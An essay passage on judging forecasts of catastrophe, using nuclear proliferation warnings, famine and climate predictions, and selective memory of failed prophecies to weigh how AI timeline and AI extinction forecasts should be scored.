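In December 1960 C. P. Snow, a British novelist and physicist, told American scientists that if the nuclear powers did not restrain the arms race, other countries would build bombs, and within ten years at most some of the bombs would go off. He called this a certainty. The powers did show some restraint in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests. But the American and Soviet arsenals together nearly doubled during the decade, and China tested a bomb in 1964. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. The conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off, but neither crash caused a nuclear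 explosion.

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. By the end of the 1970s at most eight did, counting India, which had tested a device, and South Africa, which was building its first.

In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 specialists in security and the spread of weapons. On average they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29%, and no attack took place in that time.

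#### What a quiet decade proves

A decade without an attack refutes Snow's claim of certainty, as far as his condition held, but barely affects the specialists' 29%. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the specialists were right and that the true chance was only 3%. A quiet decade had a 71% chance of happening in the first case and 97% in the second. The reader should therefore still give the specialists a 42% chance of having been right (0.71 ÷ 1.68). The same sum for other forecasts gives:

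| Forecast chance of an attack | Chance that the forecast was right, after a quiet decade |
|---|---|
| 29% | 42% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

If the risk stayed constant, a reader would need to see ten quiet decades before giving the 29% forecast less than a 5% chance of having been right. Near misses can be more informative than quiet decades. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. Historians later learned that the crew of a Soviet submarine had come close to firing a nuclear torpedo during the crisis, which makes his estimate seem less exaggerated, even though no war followed.

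People can score a forecast of a civilisation-ending war only if the war did not happen, so every scored forecast of this kind will look like a false alarm. Rode makes the same point about climate, noting that people can observe a truly apocalyptic forecast only when it fails. To the extent that the 48 failures out of 48 were forecasts of the end of civilisation, the record would therefore look much the same whether the forecasters had good judgement or none.

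#### Warnings that defeat themselves

A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because people heeded the warning. Suppose experts correctly say that each of 20 dangers has a 50% chance of causing a disaster if nobody acts. Governments act on ten of them and cut the chance to 10%. There will be about six disasters (10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1), or 30% of the 20, instead of ten. Someone who compares that 30% with the experts' 50% will conclude that the experts exaggerated.

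Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons may have helped prevent what it forecast. He described what might happen unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded, and he signed the test ban the same year. Most countries later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Sweden gave up its plans for a bomb, and American pressure helped stop South Korea and Taiwan from building one. Some of these countries might have held back anyway, because bombs are expensive and provoke neighbours, so nobody can say how many countries would have built them without the warnings.

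Anyone whose forecast of disaster fails can claim that people heeded the warning and prevented it, so the claim needs evidence that someone acted in time and that the action would have worked. There is such evidence for Hansen's overestimate of halocarbons, because governments restricted them. The claim does not hold for the famines Ehrlich forecast for the 1970s. He had said that it was too late for crash programmes, and the population grew almost exactly as the UN had projected, so smaller families cannot explain why the famines never came. Plant breeders had also begun their work long before he wrote.

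Forecasters can protect themselves by stating in advance what they assume others will do. Hansen published three scenarios with different emissions, so people could later judge his physics separately from his guesses about industry. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project similarly began forecasting on the assumption that no government slows AI down. If a treaty then delays AGI, scorers should not count the delay as an error.

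### Which AI forecasts resemble which record

Forecasts of AI test scores and time horizons most resemble climate and population projections, because the results are measured often and the methods are public, so forecasters soon find out if they are wrong. These AI forecasts have also fared reasonably well, and forecasters outside the AI companies have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it.

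But AI forecasters have less established knowledge to work from. Climate modellers rely on physical laws that stay the same even as people's understanding of them changes. Demographers know that most people who will be alive in ten years are alive already. No similar law ties computing power to what an AI can do, and METR's doubling time fell from seven months to about four within a few years. The closest equivalent of Hausfather's correction for forcing is John Crox's check of Davidson's model. The check explained why the forecast had been late, but it could not confirm the link between computing power and AGI because AGI had not arrived.

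Forecasting the date of AGI is more like Ehrlich's forecast of famine than the UN's forecast of population, because it requires predicting both that a trend will continue and what the trend will cause. The UN was right about the number of people, while Ehrlich was wrong about hunger. A forecaster could similarly be right about every AI test score in 2028 and wrong about whether AI can then replace an office worker. Ege Erdil and Karthik Tadepalli both doubt the inference from test scores to replacing workers.

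However, Ehrlich's failure gives little support to long timelines. He was wrong because scientists and farmers solved a hard problem faster than he thought they could. Solving hard problems quickly would bring AGI sooner, so someone who shares Simon's faith in human ingenuity should expect it earlier, other things being equal. Ehrlich also could not cause a famine by predicting one, whereas the companies that forecast AGI are spending enormous sums to build it. Past promises by people building a technology may therefore be more useful for judging the companies' dates than past warnings of doom.

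Predictions that AI will kill everyone are most like predictions of nuclear war. They concern a single event, provide no feedback before it happens, and will always look like false alarms to anyone alive to score them. That last problem does not apply as easily to predictions of when AGI will arrive, because many people would probably be alive to notice it. Citing Snow and Ehrlich against predictions of extinction is fair when the forecaster claims certainty.

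### The failures people remember

Critics who list failed prophecies usually start with the famous ones. Demsas (2026) was still attacking Paul Ehrlich nine months after his death, in the December article *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*. Few people remember the British meteorologist John Sawyer, who in 1972 correctly forecast roughly how much the world would warm by 2000. Hausfather and colleagues' sample includes his projection.

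This can badly distort the count. Suppose half of 100 dated warnings come true, and people remember half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. They will remember 25 failures and 5 successes, and conclude that 83% of warnings are false. Successes are easy to forget because a disaster that happens becomes ordinary history, and a disaster that people prevent gives them no event to remember. Chemists correctly warned in 1974 that common halocarbons would damage the ozone layer, but lists of famous predictions seldom include their warning.

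Such lists also leave out people who wrongly said that nothing would happen. In a 1933 speech, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, annoyed by reports of the speech, soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction and began to worry about its use in a bomb. If a list of nuclear forecasts included Rutherford and Szilard along with Snow and Kennedy, its errors would not all be on the alarming side.

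The same problem affects the contrast between scientists and campaigners. Hausfather and colleagues searched for every early paper that met fixed criteria, and the UN publishes projections on a schedule whether or not they turn out well. Rode and Fischbeck collected only predictions of catastrophe, which leaves out campaigners who made modest forecasts. This difference must explain some of the gap between the two records, but probably not all of it, since campaigners often didn't mention uncertainty. A fair test would check every dated forecast that a fixed set of environmental groups published in, say, 1990, including the modest ones.

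If 2027 ends without AGI, *AI 2027* could be remembered as another failed forecast, as Yudkowsky feared, whereas if AGI does arrive that year, people will be more concerned with AGI itself than with who predicted it.
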